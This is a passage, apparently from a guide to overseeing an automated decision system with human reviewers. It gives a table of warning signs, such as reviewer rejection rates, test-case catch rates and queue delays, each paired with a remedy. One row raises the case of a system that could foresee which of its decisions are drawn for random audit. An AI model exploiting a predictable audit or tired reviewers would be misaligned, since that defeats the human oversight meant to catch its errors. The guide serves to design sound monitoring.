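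| Share of triggered calls in which the reviewer rejects the overseer's preferred action | Close to zero, while reviewers still catch the test cases | Trigger fewer calls |
| Share of harmful test cases that reviewers catch | Falls over a shift or from month to month | Shorten shifts, and add more test cases with feedback |
| Share of harmless test cases that reviewers refuse | Rises | Check the wording of the calls and the instructions to reviewers |
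| Waiting time of the slowest 5% of triggered calls | Exceeds the time for which waiting is safe | Add staff, or make the rule depend on the queue |
| Number of calls per hour with the same cause | Jumps suddenly | Suspend the affected work, and answer the calls as a group |
| Calls that expire without an answer | Any, where delay is dangerous | Change the default action or the shifts |
| Make-up of the random sample compared with all confident decisions | Differs by more than chance would explain | Repair the draw, and check whether the system could foresee it |
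| Answers to similar cases under different messages | Differ by more than chance would explain | Store the message with each answer, and train on it |

The operator should read some of these together. If reviewers reject fewer of the overseer's decisions each month, test cases help show whether the overseer has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking closely. If reviewers still catch 60% of the harmful test cases, the improvement is probably real, at least for the kinds of harm that the tests cover. If they now catch only 20%, three errors found in 980 random cases would suggest that there were about 15, and the operator should deal with the reviewers' workload before letting the overseer make fewer calls.
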